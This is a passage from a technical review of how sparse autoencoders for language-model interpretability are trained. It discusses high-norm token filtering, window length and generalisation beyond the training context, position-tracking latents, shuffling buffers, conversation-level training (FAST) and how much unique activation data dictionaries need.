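A filter discards the whole vector, not just the part that makes it long. This loses nothing specific to the text if the vector comes from a BOS token, but if it comes from an ordinary first word, it loses the activation that word has with no preceding context. The same word usually appears elsewhere in the sample.

Some high-norm tokens occur after the start of a text. First tokens made up about 1.3% of Delisle and Tan's sample, but high-norm tokens made up 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B. Even if every first token was above the cutoff, about a third of the high-norm tokens in Qwen and more than half in Pythia-1.4B were at later positions, where activations can depend on the preceding text.

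The closest evidence about what they contain comes from Delisle and Tan's tests of PC1. In eight language models, they trained classifiers for the same topic, sentiment and emotion tasks on complete activations, averaged over up to 64 tokens. Removing PC1 changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy was 38% to 40% with PC1 alone and 79% to 86% with the full activation. So PC1 holds little information about topic or mood, and removing it from the dictionary's input is unlikely to lose many latents for them.

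These results support bypass more than filtering, because they provide little evidence about the rest of a long vector. Averaging over 64 tokens would hide information that exists only at one or two of them. The earlier edits to Qwen's PC1 values suggest that the model needs information about which later tokens are extreme. That information could only mark attention sinks, or the same tokens could also store something about the text.

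Evidence from vision models makes the second possibility more plausible. Delisle and Tan cite research in which image models reused unimportant background patches, whose activations had unusually large norms, for internal computation. A filter would remove those intermediate results from the sample. Language models might do something similar at punctuation, line breaks or chat markers, where a summary of the preceding text could be useful.

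Researchers can easily check what the filter removes by saving the token, position and norm of each discarded vector. If nearly all are first tokens, the filter does little harm. If many are separators deep in a document, bypass is safer, because it keeps those tokens in the sample and removes only one direction from their activations.

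## Context length: what the training window contains and how far a dictionary generalises beyond it

Window length affects how much context the activations in a sample have, as well as the number of extreme first tokens. With 128-token windows, no activation has more than 127 tokens of context. A sample drawn from short windows also contains many more activations from near the start of a window, where the model has processed only a few tokens.

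### Short windows repeat short prefixes

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue in *Tokenized SAEs* that the beginnings of training windows push a dictionary towards memorising common words and phrases. If each window is a BOS token followed by text from a random place in a document, the activation at the first text token depends only on that token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so only 50,257 activations are possible at that position. A billion activations from 128-token windows include about 7.8 million from it, an average of about 155 copies of each possible activation. With 2,048-token windows, the average falls to about ten.

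Short phrases, or n-grams, also repeat. In OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, many occur over a million times as often as an arbitrary phrase, so a dictionary gains a lot by reconstructing these few phrases accurately.

Exact repeats are only a small part of the sample, however. The five positions after the BOS token make up 4% of a 128-token window and 0.2% of a 2,048-token one. The argument depends more on a second claim, that the last few tokens largely determine an activation even deep in a text. Dooms and Wilhelm compared GPT-2's activations with those it produced from only the last few tokens, and found that three tokens generally gave an adequate approximation at every layer. If so, the activation for "of the" at position 500 is close to the one at position 2, and common phrases form dense clusters in the sample at any window length, even though longer windows contain proportionally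 fewer exact copies.

The comparison used cosine similarity, which may exaggerate this. Delisle and Tan cite earlier research in which a few extreme coordinates dominated the cosine similarity between activations, so two activations can look alike because they share those coordinates. Another of Dooms and Wilhelm's tests avoids most of this problem. For each prompt, they looked for the vocabulary token that, when run on its own, gave the activation closest to the one at the end of the prompt. More than 20% of the time, it was the prompt's last token or a near-identical one, even in a Gemma model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Shared coordinates would make all the candidates look similar, so they can't explain why the last token or a near-identical one was so often the closest. But in many of the other cases a different token was closer, so context also has a large effect.

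### How many latents respond to single words

Dooms and Wilhelm then examined RES-JB, a public set of GPT-2 small dictionaries trained on 128-token windows. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. In the layer-8 dictionary, 76% of latents activated on at least one token presented alone. A minority did not activate on any of the 212,000 most common phrases of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings.

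Reconstruction error followed the same pattern. In layers 5, 8 and 11, the dictionaries reconstructed frequent tokens more accurately than rare ones, and with fewer latents. The effect was weaker for pairs of tokens.

The latents counted in these figures may still be useful. One that activates on the word "recipe" by itself may also respond to cooking instructions that never use the word. The figures also don't isolate the effect of window length, because Dooms and Wilhelm trained all their own dictionaries on 256-token windows. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical dictionaries on short and long windows and count the latents in each that respond to single words.

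Their remedy leaves the window alone and adds a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The reconstruction becomes

x̂ = Dz + b + L(t)

where L(t) is the vector for the current token t. Training starts from the activation that the model gives t directly after a BOS token. The latents then only have to account for what the context adds.

At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, dictionaries with the table reached the same accuracy with about 25% fewer active latents. Fewer than 5% of their latents activated on any single token. At layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, splicing in an ordinary TopK dictionary raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6%, while a dictionary with the table raised it by 4.5%. The Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 70 million tokens, so the gap might narrow with more.

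Dooms and Wilhelm also measured how much text each latent needs. They took a latent's strongest example and gave the model increasingly long endings of it until the latent reached 90% of its maximum. With the table, more latents needed at least three tokens. In a blind rating of 20 latents per dictionary, on a scale from 1 for single words to 5 for deep meaning, the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK. They acknowledge that the sample is small, but the result agrees with the other measurements.

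The table frees latents for features that depend on context, but with 256-token windows those latents can only learn features that appear within 256 tokens.

### What longer windows cost

Lengthening the window to several thousand tokens adds little computation per token. In each layer, a language model does a fixed amount of work per token, plus some that grows with the number of earlier tokens it attends to. By a rough count for Llama-3.1-8B, the growing part is 2% of the fixed part for 1,024-token windows and 15% for 8,192-token windows. It exceeds the fixed part only at tens of thousands of tokens, and reaches about 2.5 times the fixed part at 131,072.

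The greater drawback of long windows is that they reduce variety, because a billion activations come from only 122,000 windows of 8,192 tokens. Tokens from the same window also share much of their context. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that activations are strongly correlated with recent context, whereas ordinary dictionaries treat each one as independent.

Keeping only some positions from each window restores the variety but requires more computation. If a researcher keeps 512 random positions from each 8,192-token window, a billion activations come from about 1.95 million windows, so the model must process 16 billion tokens instead of one billion. Training the dictionary still takes the same amount of computation, so the total rises by less than sixteen times.

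Random selection doesn't change the mixture of depths, so about one in eight of the kept activations still comes from the first 1,024 positions. To get a larger share from deep in a text, a researcher has to choose positions unevenly, for example by keeping only the last 512. Each of those has at least 7,680 tokens before it, but the dictionary then gets no examples from the beginning of a text.

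Long windows also need long documents, since filling them with short ones, as in the Wikipedia example earlier, adds mostly unrelated text.

### Latents that track position

Some latents respond to a token's position, so their activations during training depend directly on window length. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that activate on more than 10% of tokens in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Many researchers had suspected that these dense latents were a flaw of training.

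Sun and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 windows of 1,024 tokens. For each dense latent, they projected each activation onto the latent's direction and compared the result with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the input. They classed a latent as position-tracking if the rank correlation with one of these distances was above 0.4 in absolute value.

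Latents that track sentences and paragraphs were most common before layer 10, while those that track distance from the start of the input appeared throughout the model. The paragraph latents did not respond to artificially inserted line breaks, so they seem to follow real paragraph boundaries. Gemma doesn't add a position vector to its activations, so the model must compute these distances itself.

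A correlation of 0.4 is a low threshold, but the latents above it stood out clearly from the rest, and individual examples behaved as expected. There is also good evidence that dense latents reflect the model's activations. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of all the dense latents from layer-25 activations, and a new dictionary trained on the result learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents didn't have this effect.

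Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so representing both directions along a line takes two latents. One latent could be active in the first part of a window and its partner in the rest. Their thresholds would fit the range of positions in the training sample, such as 0 to 1,023.

A latent that tracks distance from the start can produce a value at position 50,000 even if the dictionary was never trained on that position. If the model's signal for distance levels off after a few hundred tokens, the latent will probably behave normally there. If that signal keeps growing, the latent's activation may be larger than any it had in training. Sun and colleagues measured positions only up to 1,024, so their results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

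### The failure in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 provides the clearest case of dictionaries failing beyond their training window. In early 2024, researchers disagreed about how well the RES-JB dictionaries worked. One measured a far larger loss than the published figures because that researcher's measurements used text of any length, while the published ones used 128-token windows, the length used in training.

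A more detailed test ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through GPT-2 small in windows of 1,024 tokens and measured each position separately. The reconstruction error, the number of active latents and the extra prediction loss all looked normal up to position 128, then rose sharply. Early layers deteriorated most, and the layer-0 dictionary failed as soon as the text passed the training length. In the last layers, quality did not drop until about 200 tokens.

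The cause in layer 0 is easy to identify. GPT-2 has a learned position vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the vector for the token. The layer-0 activation is simply

x = token vector + position vector

so a dictionary trained on 128-token windows has encountered every common token but only 128 of the 1,024 position vectors.

The layer-0 dictionary had about 24,600 latents, of which only around 50 tracked position. Each covered a range of neighbouring positions, because neighbouring position vectors are similar. The dictionary had no latents for position vectors past position 128. Some latents for early positions activated there instead, so the reconstruction contained the wrong position. The error was larger than a random vector of similar length would have produced.

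Latents for words also failed. Researchers found a latent for arrows that also activated on the unrelated token "leep" late in a text. Training had not pushed the encoder to cancel position vectors beyond the first 128. Suppose the latent has an offset of −1 and "leep" contributes 0.3 to its score. If no position vector in the first 128 contributes more than 0.2, the latent stays inactive on "leep" throughout training. A later position vector might contribute 1.5, which would bring the score to 0.8 and activate the latent.

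This explanation is less certain for later layers. Activations after the first layer have about ten times the norm of those in layer 0, so the original position vector makes up only a small part of them. The encoder may instead be poor at separating features on any unfamiliar input. One of the researchers proposed adding the correct position vector to the reconstruction to test how much of the error it accounts for, but the discussion doesn't include a result.

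Activation size wasn't the cause, because activations at later positions had slightly smaller norms than earlier ones. A dictionary also doesn't always fail as soon as it exceeds its training length. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on 64-token windows, and Delisle and Tan ran two of them, for layer 8, on 128-token windows. The FVU was 15% and 18% on normalised activations. These averages over the whole window could hide worse reconstruction in the second half, but a failure as severe as the one in layer 0 would probably have raised them further.

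### Why Pythia behaves differently

Pythia uses rotary position embeddings, which add nothing to the activation. When an attention head compares two tokens, it first rotates their query and key vectors, which it uses for the comparison, by angles proportional to their positions. For one pair of coordinates, the comparison between positions p and q depends on the angle

pω − qω = (p − q)ω

where ω is the rotation per position. Tokens at positions 10 and 13 therefore have the same relative rotation as tokens at positions 5,010 and 5,013.

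In layer 0, a word has exactly the same activation at every position, so no unfamiliar position vector is added to tokens beyond a 128-token training window. Activations in deeper layers can still differ from those in training, since attention may bring in information from thousands of tokens earlier.

An early test was consistent with this explanation. A dictionary for an early layer of Pythia-70M, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, showed no sudden rise in error on longer text. Its training sequences also varied in length and had padding in front, but this difference alone would probably not prevent the rise in a GPT-2 dictionary, because sequences of at most 128 tokens never contain the later position vectors.

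Llama, Gemma and Qwen models also use rotary embeddings, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to them. Whether their dictionaries work at every length still needs to be tested separately.

### When the score worsens but the dictionary doesn't

Testing a dictionary on longer windows also changes how many extreme tokens the test contains. Delisle and Tan evaluated a released dictionary on windows of three lengths. The dictionary was for the middle of Pythia-160M and had 32,768 latents, with 32 active per token.

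| Window (tokens) | PC1's share of variance | FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

By the usual score, the dictionary's error is five times as large on the longest windows as on the shortest. Outside PC1, the error is slightly smaller.

By the formula given earlier, nearly all of the FVU is the content FVU multiplied by the share of variance outside PC1. This product is 0.124 × 19.4% = 2.4% for the 128-token windows and 0.670 × 17.8% = 11.9% for the 2,049-token windows. If the content FVU had stayed at its 128-token level, the FVU on the longest windows would have been 2.2%, slightly lower than on the 128-token windows.

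The dilution of extreme tokens described earlier explains almost all of the fall in PC1's share. At 128 tokens, the variance along PC1 is 7.1 times the variance in all other directions together. If each window contributes a fixed number of extreme tokens, this ratio should fall in inverse proportion to window length, to 1.8 at 512 tokens and 0.44 at about 2,048. The measured ratios are 2.0 and 0.49.

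One limitation of the test is that some of the longest windows contain parts of different documents, joined by end-of-sequence tokens. Only 22 of these separators appear in about 49 windows, so at least about 27 windows must each come from a single document. Leaving the separators out changed content FVU only from 17.80% to 17.82%.

Delisle and Tan give the dictionary's size and sparsity but not its training window, which is the more serious limitation for judging generalisation. If that window was about 2,000 tokens, the longest test was within the training range. Their result is strong evidence that the usual score is misleading when window length changes, but only weak evidence that dictionaries generalise to longer text.

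Extreme tokens can also make a dictionary look worse than it is. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measured the share of the activations' squared length that dictionaries recover. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all the reconstruction error. Some of these tokens came after the first position, and they were usually digits in one collection of text and early words in the other. Excluding the extreme tokens changed this share by less than 0.03 for the four other models, but by much more for Qwen3-8B.

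If the number of such tokens per window is fixed, longer windows would make this Qwen dictionary look better, but they make the Pythia one look worse. A test of context length should score ordinary tokens separately, report the error at each position, and use the same documents at every length, since long documents may simply be harder to reconstruct.

### Tests on longer text

He et al. trained dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B on the first 1,024 tokens of each document, then tested them on longer text. They used the first 8,192 tokens of 166 longer documents from L-Eval, a benchmark of long texts. In the last 1,024 of those tokens, the mean squared error was 0.0086, 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55.

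The number of active latents per token could change because He and colleagues replaced the fixed limit of 50 with a threshold after training. Extra latents normally reduce the error, so the increase would probably have been more than 12% with exactly 50 per token. Even so, the degradation is far milder than the failure in GPT-2.

Some of the increase may not be due to length, because He and colleagues compared the end of the L-Eval documents with their training text, which is a different collection. Comparing the first and last 1,024 tokens of the same documents would separate the effect of length from the effect of changing the text. He and colleagues trained without the start token, where Llama's extreme activations occur, so the dilution that distorted the Pythia scores is probably a smaller problem here.

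They also report that the deterioration levels off at around 8,192 tokens, but the test ends there, so it can't show whether the error stays level at longer contexts. That length is about 4% of the 200,000-token agent transcript considered earlier. He and colleagues expect that a little further training on long text would improve the dictionaries, but they left this for future work.

Reconstruction quality can be very steady within the training window. *AdaptiveK* (2025) tested a dictionary that was trained on 1,024-token windows and adjusts the number of active latents to the complexity of the text. Its reconstruction scores varied by less than 5% between positions, and the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction stayed between 0.954 and 0.957. The test didn't go beyond 1,024 tokens, so it doesn't measure generalisation to longer text.

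Researchers have also used dictionaries on much longer documents without measuring reconstruction. *S3-Attention* (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and used them to help models retrieve relevant parts of long inputs. Average input length ranged from 3,619 to 18,409 tokens across its question-answering tasks. The method can work if the latents respond to the right topics, even if they reconstruct the activations badly.

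*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tested two kinds of dictionary on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, roughly 150 times as long as the average training example. One encodes each token separately, and the other encodes the average activation over a stretch of text. When the paper compared how well each kind's most active latents described a document, the per-token dictionary identified high-level concepts less reliably. The comparison doesn't establish whether length was the reason, since a per-token dictionary may favour common words in short texts too.

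### Low error without a latent for the feature

Even if He and colleagues' dictionaries had shown no increase in error, a feature that appears only after thousands of tokens could still lack its own latent.

Existing latents can sometimes combine to reconstruct a new feature. For example, the feature might have direction (0.6, 0.8) while the dictionary has latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Activating these at 0.6 and 0.8 reproduces the feature exactly. If the new feature is an instruction that the user has withdrawn, and the two latents stand for instructions and negation, a person reading the active latents would see both but find nothing specific to withdrawn instructions. A real dictionary has thousands of latents to combine, though a limit on how many can be active makes an exact match less likely.

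Rare features also barely affect the average. If a deep-context feature is present on one token in a thousand and accounts for 10% of the variance on those tokens, missing it completely would add about 0.01 percentage points to the FVU. That increase would be too small to notice in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where Delisle and Tan measured an FVU of 32% to 37% for two of He and colleagues' dictionaries, even on 128-token windows.

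Dictionaries that represent context differently can also reconstruct equally well. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders whose latents can carry information across many tokens, and reports that they reconstruct as well as standard ones at an equal number of activations per token.

The rise from 50 to 55 active latents in He and colleagues' test is ambiguous for the same reason. The five extra latents might be responding correctly to the richer content of long documents, combining to approximate a feature that has no latent, or activating incorrectly, as the arrow latent did in GPT-2. To tell these apart, someone would have to check whether the meanings of the latents active late in the documents fit the text.

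## Shuffling and activation buffers

A longer window gives each activation more context but also produces a longer run of similar activations. Two tokens from the same recipe page share a language, a subject and a style, and attention has given both information from much of the same earlier text. He and colleagues cite this correlation as their reason for shuffling.

Correlation makes a batch less informative than its size suggests. Suppose a batch contains B activations, m from each window, and the gradients of two activations from the same window have an average correlation of ρ. A standard result in statistics gives the variance of the batch's average gradient as

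(σ²/B) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where σ² is the variance of one activation's gradient. For independent activations the bracket is 1. If the batch consists of four whole windows of 1,024 tokens and ρ is 0.05, the bracket is about 52, so 4,096 activations estimate the gradient no better than 79 independent ones would. If the same number come at random from a pool of a million activations, each shares its window with only about four others. The bracket falls to 1.2, and the batch is worth about 3,400 independent activations. The value 0.05 is only an illustration, since none of the groups discussed here reports a measured one.

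Shuffling makes each training step less noisy and prevents long runs of steps on one kind of text, although the dictionary trains on the same activations either way. If forty consecutive batches come from legal contracts, latents for other subjects get no gradient, and the rest of the dictionary shifts towards contracts until the text changes.

### How a buffer works

Most groups shuffle within a buffer because they don't want to store the whole sample. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, describe a common version:

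1. Run the language model on text until the buffer is full of activations.
2. Shuffle the whole buffer.
3. Train the dictionary on half of the buffer, one batch at a time.
4. Refill the empty half with activations from new text, and go back to step 2.

Their buffer holds 262,144 activations and their batches hold 128. A 2,048-token window makes up 1/128 of the buffer, so it contributes one activation to each batch on average.

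Keeping half of the buffer mixes windows that the model processed at different times. After each shuffle, every activation has a 50% chance of being used in that round. Training therefore uses about half of a window's activations in the first round, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. If each round emptied the buffer completely, windows that entered together would always be used in the same round.

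Farnik and colleagues write that shuffling reduces variance in the training signal, as the formula above predicts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* instead cites training instability as the reason to shuffle, and reports that a million tokens give a reasonably uniform shuffle. Neither paper compares a shuffled run with an unshuffled one.

### Shuffling more data than fits in memory

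Storing all the activations allows a complete shuffle, but the data may be far too large for one machine's memory. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how the company handled 100 billion activations of 1 KB each, or 100 TB in total.

Its early method split the output among many jobs. Each job read the entire dataset and wrote only its own share of the shuffled result. If each job wrote 100 GB, a 100 TB dataset would need 1,000 jobs, which together would read 100,000 TB. The shuffle took hours at first, and later it took days.

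The replacement works in passes. Suppose the dataset is 10 TB and each job can hold 100 GB in memory. In the first pass, each of 100 jobs reads a different 100 GB, shuffles it and writes it out as 100 files of 1 GB. Together, the first files from all the jobs are a random 1% of the dataset, or 100 GB. In the second pass, one job loads those files, shuffles them and writes the first 1% of the final order. Other jobs do the same for the other 99 groups of files.

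Each pass makes the remaining shuffles 100 times smaller. One pass can handle 100 GB, two can handle 10 TB and three can handle 1 PB, so Anthropic's 100 TB needs three. Each pass reads the data once, so the three passes read 300 TB in total.

### Does the order of the data matter?

In a post meant to recruit engineers, Anthropic says that it shuffles to stop dictionaries from learning "spurious, order-dependent patterns", but it gives no experiment to support this. A standard dictionary can't literally learn such patterns, because it encodes each activation separately, without access to its neighbours. Order can only affect the weights that training produces. For example, the dictionary might fit the last documents in the run slightly better, although decaying the learning rate towards zero should limit this.

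The best-known evidence against shuffling is a small experiment by Conmy (2023), in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, which trained dictionaries on the MLP of a one-layer language model. He normally shuffled a buffer of 524,288 activations from 128-token windows, and expected training to get much worse without shuffling. Instead, all three unshuffled runs were on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other run had both fewer active latents and a smaller effect on the language model's predictions.

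Conmy did not recommend giving up shuffling. He called the post a quick one. He tested on only 100 pieces of text and measured sparsity and prediction loss, but not whether the latents were interpretable. His data loader still shuffled the documents, so consecutive windows came from unrelated texts. The unshuffled runs had fewer training steps than some of the others, which makes their good scores more surprising.

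A later paper that Conmy co-authored, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), reached a different result on a larger model. It reports in a footnote, without numbers, that shuffling the buffer of a million activations was important for Pythia-2.8B with windows of 2,048 tokens. Both the model and the window length had changed, so the result doesn't show which one made shuffling matter.

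The variance formula suggests that window length could be enough to explain the difference between the two experiments. Both used batches of 4,096 activations, so an unshuffled batch contains 32 of Conmy's windows but only two of the Pythia windows. A one-layer model also has little opportunity to pass shared context between tokens, so its ρ is probably lower.

Researchers had a similar argument in an online discussion about Gao and colleagues' dictionaries, which were trained on batches of 131,072 tokens with 64-token windows. One participant noted that each batch already contained 2,048 separate windows, and doubted that fully random tokens would be much more efficient. He thought even 64 windows of 2,048 tokens might do about as well.

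One of the researchers who had trained the dictionaries replied that shuffling makes training more efficient. He was confident that unshuffled training would eventually reach the same result with a properly tuned learning rate and batch size, but he expected it to waste a substantial amount of computation. A batch with 64 copies of every token gives the same gradient as a batch 64 times smaller, but takes 64 times as much computation to process. Correlated tokens waste computation in the same way, though less severely. He also noted that training with batches of 131,072 and 4,096 tokens had taken roughly the same total number of tokens to reach the same quality. The extra tokens in the larger batch were therefore useful, and replacing some of them with near-duplicates would make training less efficient.

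The table applies the formula to unshuffled batches, with a high and a low value of ρ.

| Unshuffled batch | Windows in the batch | Worth in independent activations, ρ = 0.05 | Worth in independent activations, ρ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens, windows of 128 | 32 | 560 | 2,500 |
| 4,096 tokens, windows of 2,048 | 2 | 40 | 360 |
| 131,072 tokens, windows of 64 | 2,048 | 31,600 | 99,700 |
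| 131,072 tokens, windows of 2,048 | 64 | 1,300 | 11,700 |

With 64-token windows, the effective batch size falls modestly if ρ is low and by a factor of four if it is high. With 2,048-token windows, even the low value cuts the effective batch size to less than a tenth of the actual size, so the claim that 64 long windows would do about as well holds only if ρ is well below 0.005. The first participant later conceded that larger models may share more context between tokens, in which case not shuffling would do more harm. He suggested comparing the cosine similarity of activations within a window and between windows. This would take little compute, but the researchers should first remove PC1, which can distort cosine similarity.

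The two sides agree about the final dictionary more than Anthropic's wording suggests. Neither expects unshuffled training to produce different latents if it runs long enough with suitable settings, though nobody in the discussion published a test of this. Real training runs have a limited length, so a large loss of efficiency can still leave some latents unlearned.

### Training on whole conversations

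Li and colleagues' method, FAST (Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training), changes how text passes through the language model. Despite its name, it does not test data order, because it then shuffles the activations in the buffer described above.

FAST avoids block training, which joins documents together and cuts the result into windows of equal length. A window may begin in the middle of one conversation and continue into an unrelated one, and attention can carry information from the first into the second. FAST instead runs each conversation through the model separately, in the model's chat format, and truncates it at 8,192 tokens.

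Li and colleagues compared FAST with block training on windows of 2,048 tokens, using either the Pile or the same 4.8 million conversations as FAST. They trained ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries on seven instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, with 41 million tokens for each dictionary.

FAST's headline result is for a ReLU dictionary in Qwen2.5-7B, where its reconstruction error is 0.6468 and the baseline's is 5.1985. These are base-2 logarithms, so the baseline's error is about 23 times as large. Both figures cover only special tokens, and this baseline was trained on the Pile, which contains no chat format. Block training on the same conversations as FAST had 1.8 times FAST's error on special tokens but only 6% more over all tokens.

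FAST did better on most other measures too. In Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4o judged 21.1% of its latents to have a clear pattern, compared with 10.2% for dictionaries trained on blocks of conversations and 7.0% for those trained on the Pile. In Qwen2.5-3B, splicing in a dictionary trained on blocks of conversations changed the model's prediction loss by about 40%, while splicing in one trained with FAST changed it by less than 0.2%.

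The advantage isn't as consistent as the paper claims. For one JumpReLU dictionary in an early layer of Llama-3.2-3B, FAST had about 23 times the overall error of block training on conversations. In layer 14 of Llama-3.2-1B, FAST's error was 71 times smaller than the conversation baseline's with JumpReLU, but less than 1% smaller with ReLU. Different numbers of active latents per token could explain this contrast, because they affect the error and JumpReLU thresholds can settle at different levels even with the same penalty. The paper's metrics don't include these numbers.

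Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to less noisy gradients. They write the block-training gradient as the gradient from a conversation processed alone plus a term caused by the unrelated text before it. If that term averages zero and is uncorrelated with the rest, it adds variance without adding signal. They measure the effect by dividing the squared length of the average gradient by the gradient's variance. For Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio started at 0.50 with FAST and about 0.25 with the two baselines. After 100 steps, it was 0.37 with FAST and about 0.23 with the baselines.

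A more controlled test placed 512 tokens of unrelated text in front of each conversation and left the other FAST settings alone. The ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.28 at the start and from 0.37 to 0.20 after 100 steps. It also fell in Qwen2.5-7B, but at some steps the difference was only 0.01 or 0.02. This is good evidence that unrelated text makes early gradients noisier. However, 100 steps are about 0.03% of a full run of 320,000, and the paper doesn't report whether the finished dictionaries were worse. It also doesn't specify whether the training sample included activations from the added text, which would have changed the mix of text.

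Extreme activations are another possible explanation for the special-token results. Qwen models often produce activations with very large norms at position zero, and a conversation in Qwen's format opens with a marker there. Separate conversations always put that marker at position zero, whereas blocks usually start with whatever token the cut falls on. If the researchers tested the dictionaries on separate conversations, as their description suggests, the block-trained dictionaries had little training on the largest-norm activations in the test.

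The improvement didn't come from a longer window. When Li and colleagues limited FAST to 2,048 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, its error hardly changed and it still clearly beat block training on the same conversations. But only 3.4% of the conversations were longer than that, so this comparison provides almost no evidence about features that need long contexts.

The paper describes one buffer with one size, so the baselines presumably shuffle their activations the same way FAST does. The design therefore can't show whether shuffling helps. A test would use identical activations in two different orders.

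FAST provides some evidence about chat markers, which earlier sections left open. Li and colleagues found the latent that activated most strongly on each special token in 1,000 conversations. They added each latent's direction to the model's activations at strengths from 15 to 200 and read the replies to ten other prompts. For the latents on markers that open a turn, they found better replies at strengths between 15 and 50, and repetition or sudden changes of language above 100.

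They conclude that such latents encode essential reasoning abilities, but ten prompts are far too few to establish that. They also don't report the effect of adding a random direction of the same size, so any mild disturbance might change replies in a similar way. The experiment shows that dictionaries learn latents for these markers when the sample includes them, and that large changes to those latents affect what the model writes, but not that the latents carry information about a particular conversation.

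### Reusing a smaller set of activations

Researchers can also train on each stored activation several times. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* did so in 2023, with up to three passes over its activations. To use repetition well, researchers need to know how many different activations a dictionary needs before repeating them works as well as training on new ones.

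In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) fixed the total number of training examples and varied how many of them were unique. A run with 1.28 billion examples could use each activation once or go through 10 million activations 128 times. They trained 96 BatchTopK dictionaries on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B on web text, with four dictionary sizes, three totals and eight levels of repetition.

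Repeating activations too many times lowered the variance explained. A dictionary with 16,000 latents trained on 128 million examples explained 58.0% of the variance when only one million activations were unique and 63.9% when all of them were. But the benefit of adding more unique activations leveled off early. The table gives the smallest number of unique activations that came within half a percentage point of the best result with 1.28 billion examples.

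| Latents | Unique activations needed | Passes over them | Storage | Best explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 153 GiB | 65.3% |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 305 GiB | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 610 GiB | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB | 72.0% |

Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 9.54 TiB. Curves flattened in the same way in an early and a late layer of Llama, in three Qwen3 models, and with TopK and JumpReLU. A dictionary with 32,000 latents needed 80 million unique activations on mathematical text and 40 million on Python code.

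To summarise these results, Koriagin and colleagues convert repeated data into an equivalent amount of fresh data. If U activations are unique and each is repeated R times after its first use, the equivalent number is

U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

where R\* measures how quickly repetition loses its value. For a dictionary with 32,000 latents, their fitted R\* is about 17. Going through 40 million activations 32 times is then worth about 600 million fresh ones, and no amount of repetition could raise this above roughly 700 million. R\* falls by about 31% each time the dictionary doubles in size, so larger dictionaries benefit less from repetition.

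A smaller unique set also makes a complete shuffle practical. The 20 million activations for the smallest dictionary take up about 164 GB, which Anthropic's method could shuffle in two passes. A researcher who can store the whole set doesn't need a rolling buffer.

The evidence for the saving is average reconstruction, which rare features barely affect. If tokens were independent, a feature present on a fraction p of them would be missing from a sample of U tokens with probability (1 − p)^U. For a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens, a sample of 20 million has a 14% chance of containing no example. Koriagin and colleagues point out that repeating the sample can't supply one.

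The problem is worse because tokens aren't independent. Suppose a feature occurs in one document in 10,000, on a tenth of that document's tokens, or once per 100,000 tokens overall. The formula predicts about 200 examples among 20 million activations, with essentially no chance of missing the feature. But if the activations come from 19,500 windows of 1,024 tokens, each from a different document, there is about a 14% chance that none of those documents contains the feature. Whether the data includes a feature tied to particular kinds of document therefore depends more on the number of documents than on the number of activations.

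In the runs with 640 million examples, scores for how well automatic descriptions fit the latents neared their best only with two to four times as many unique activations as reconstruction needed, although the scores were high throughout. Feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases that a general one should cover, got worse with more unique data at two of three dictionary sizes. Each configuration had a single run, so some of these differences may be noise. Ghosh and colleagues found that latents take longer to settle than reconstruction does, which also suggests using more activations than the table shows are needed if the aim is a reproducible dictionary.

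### A buffer full of transcripts

A buffer of a million activations holds about 980 windows of 1,024 tokens, but only five complete agent transcripts of 200,000 tokens. Even after thorough shuffling, a batch of 4,096 would contain about 800 activations from each transcript. If the correlation ρ between activations from the same transcript is 0.05, the batch would be equivalent to about 100 independent activations, and if ρ is 0.005, to about 800. Refilling half the buffer at a time helps only a little, since each refill brings in just two and a half new transcripts.

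Activations within a long agent transcript may be less correlated than those in short windows, because an agent that works for hours can move between source code, web pages and error messages. But the whole transcript shares one set of instructions and one task, so some correlation probably persists throughout.

A buffer with as many transcripts as the ordinary buffer has windows would need about 195 million activations. At 8 KiB per activation for Llama-3.1-8B, that is 1.6 TB. Most machines can't hold that in memory, but a two-pass shuffle on disk can handle up to 10 TB.

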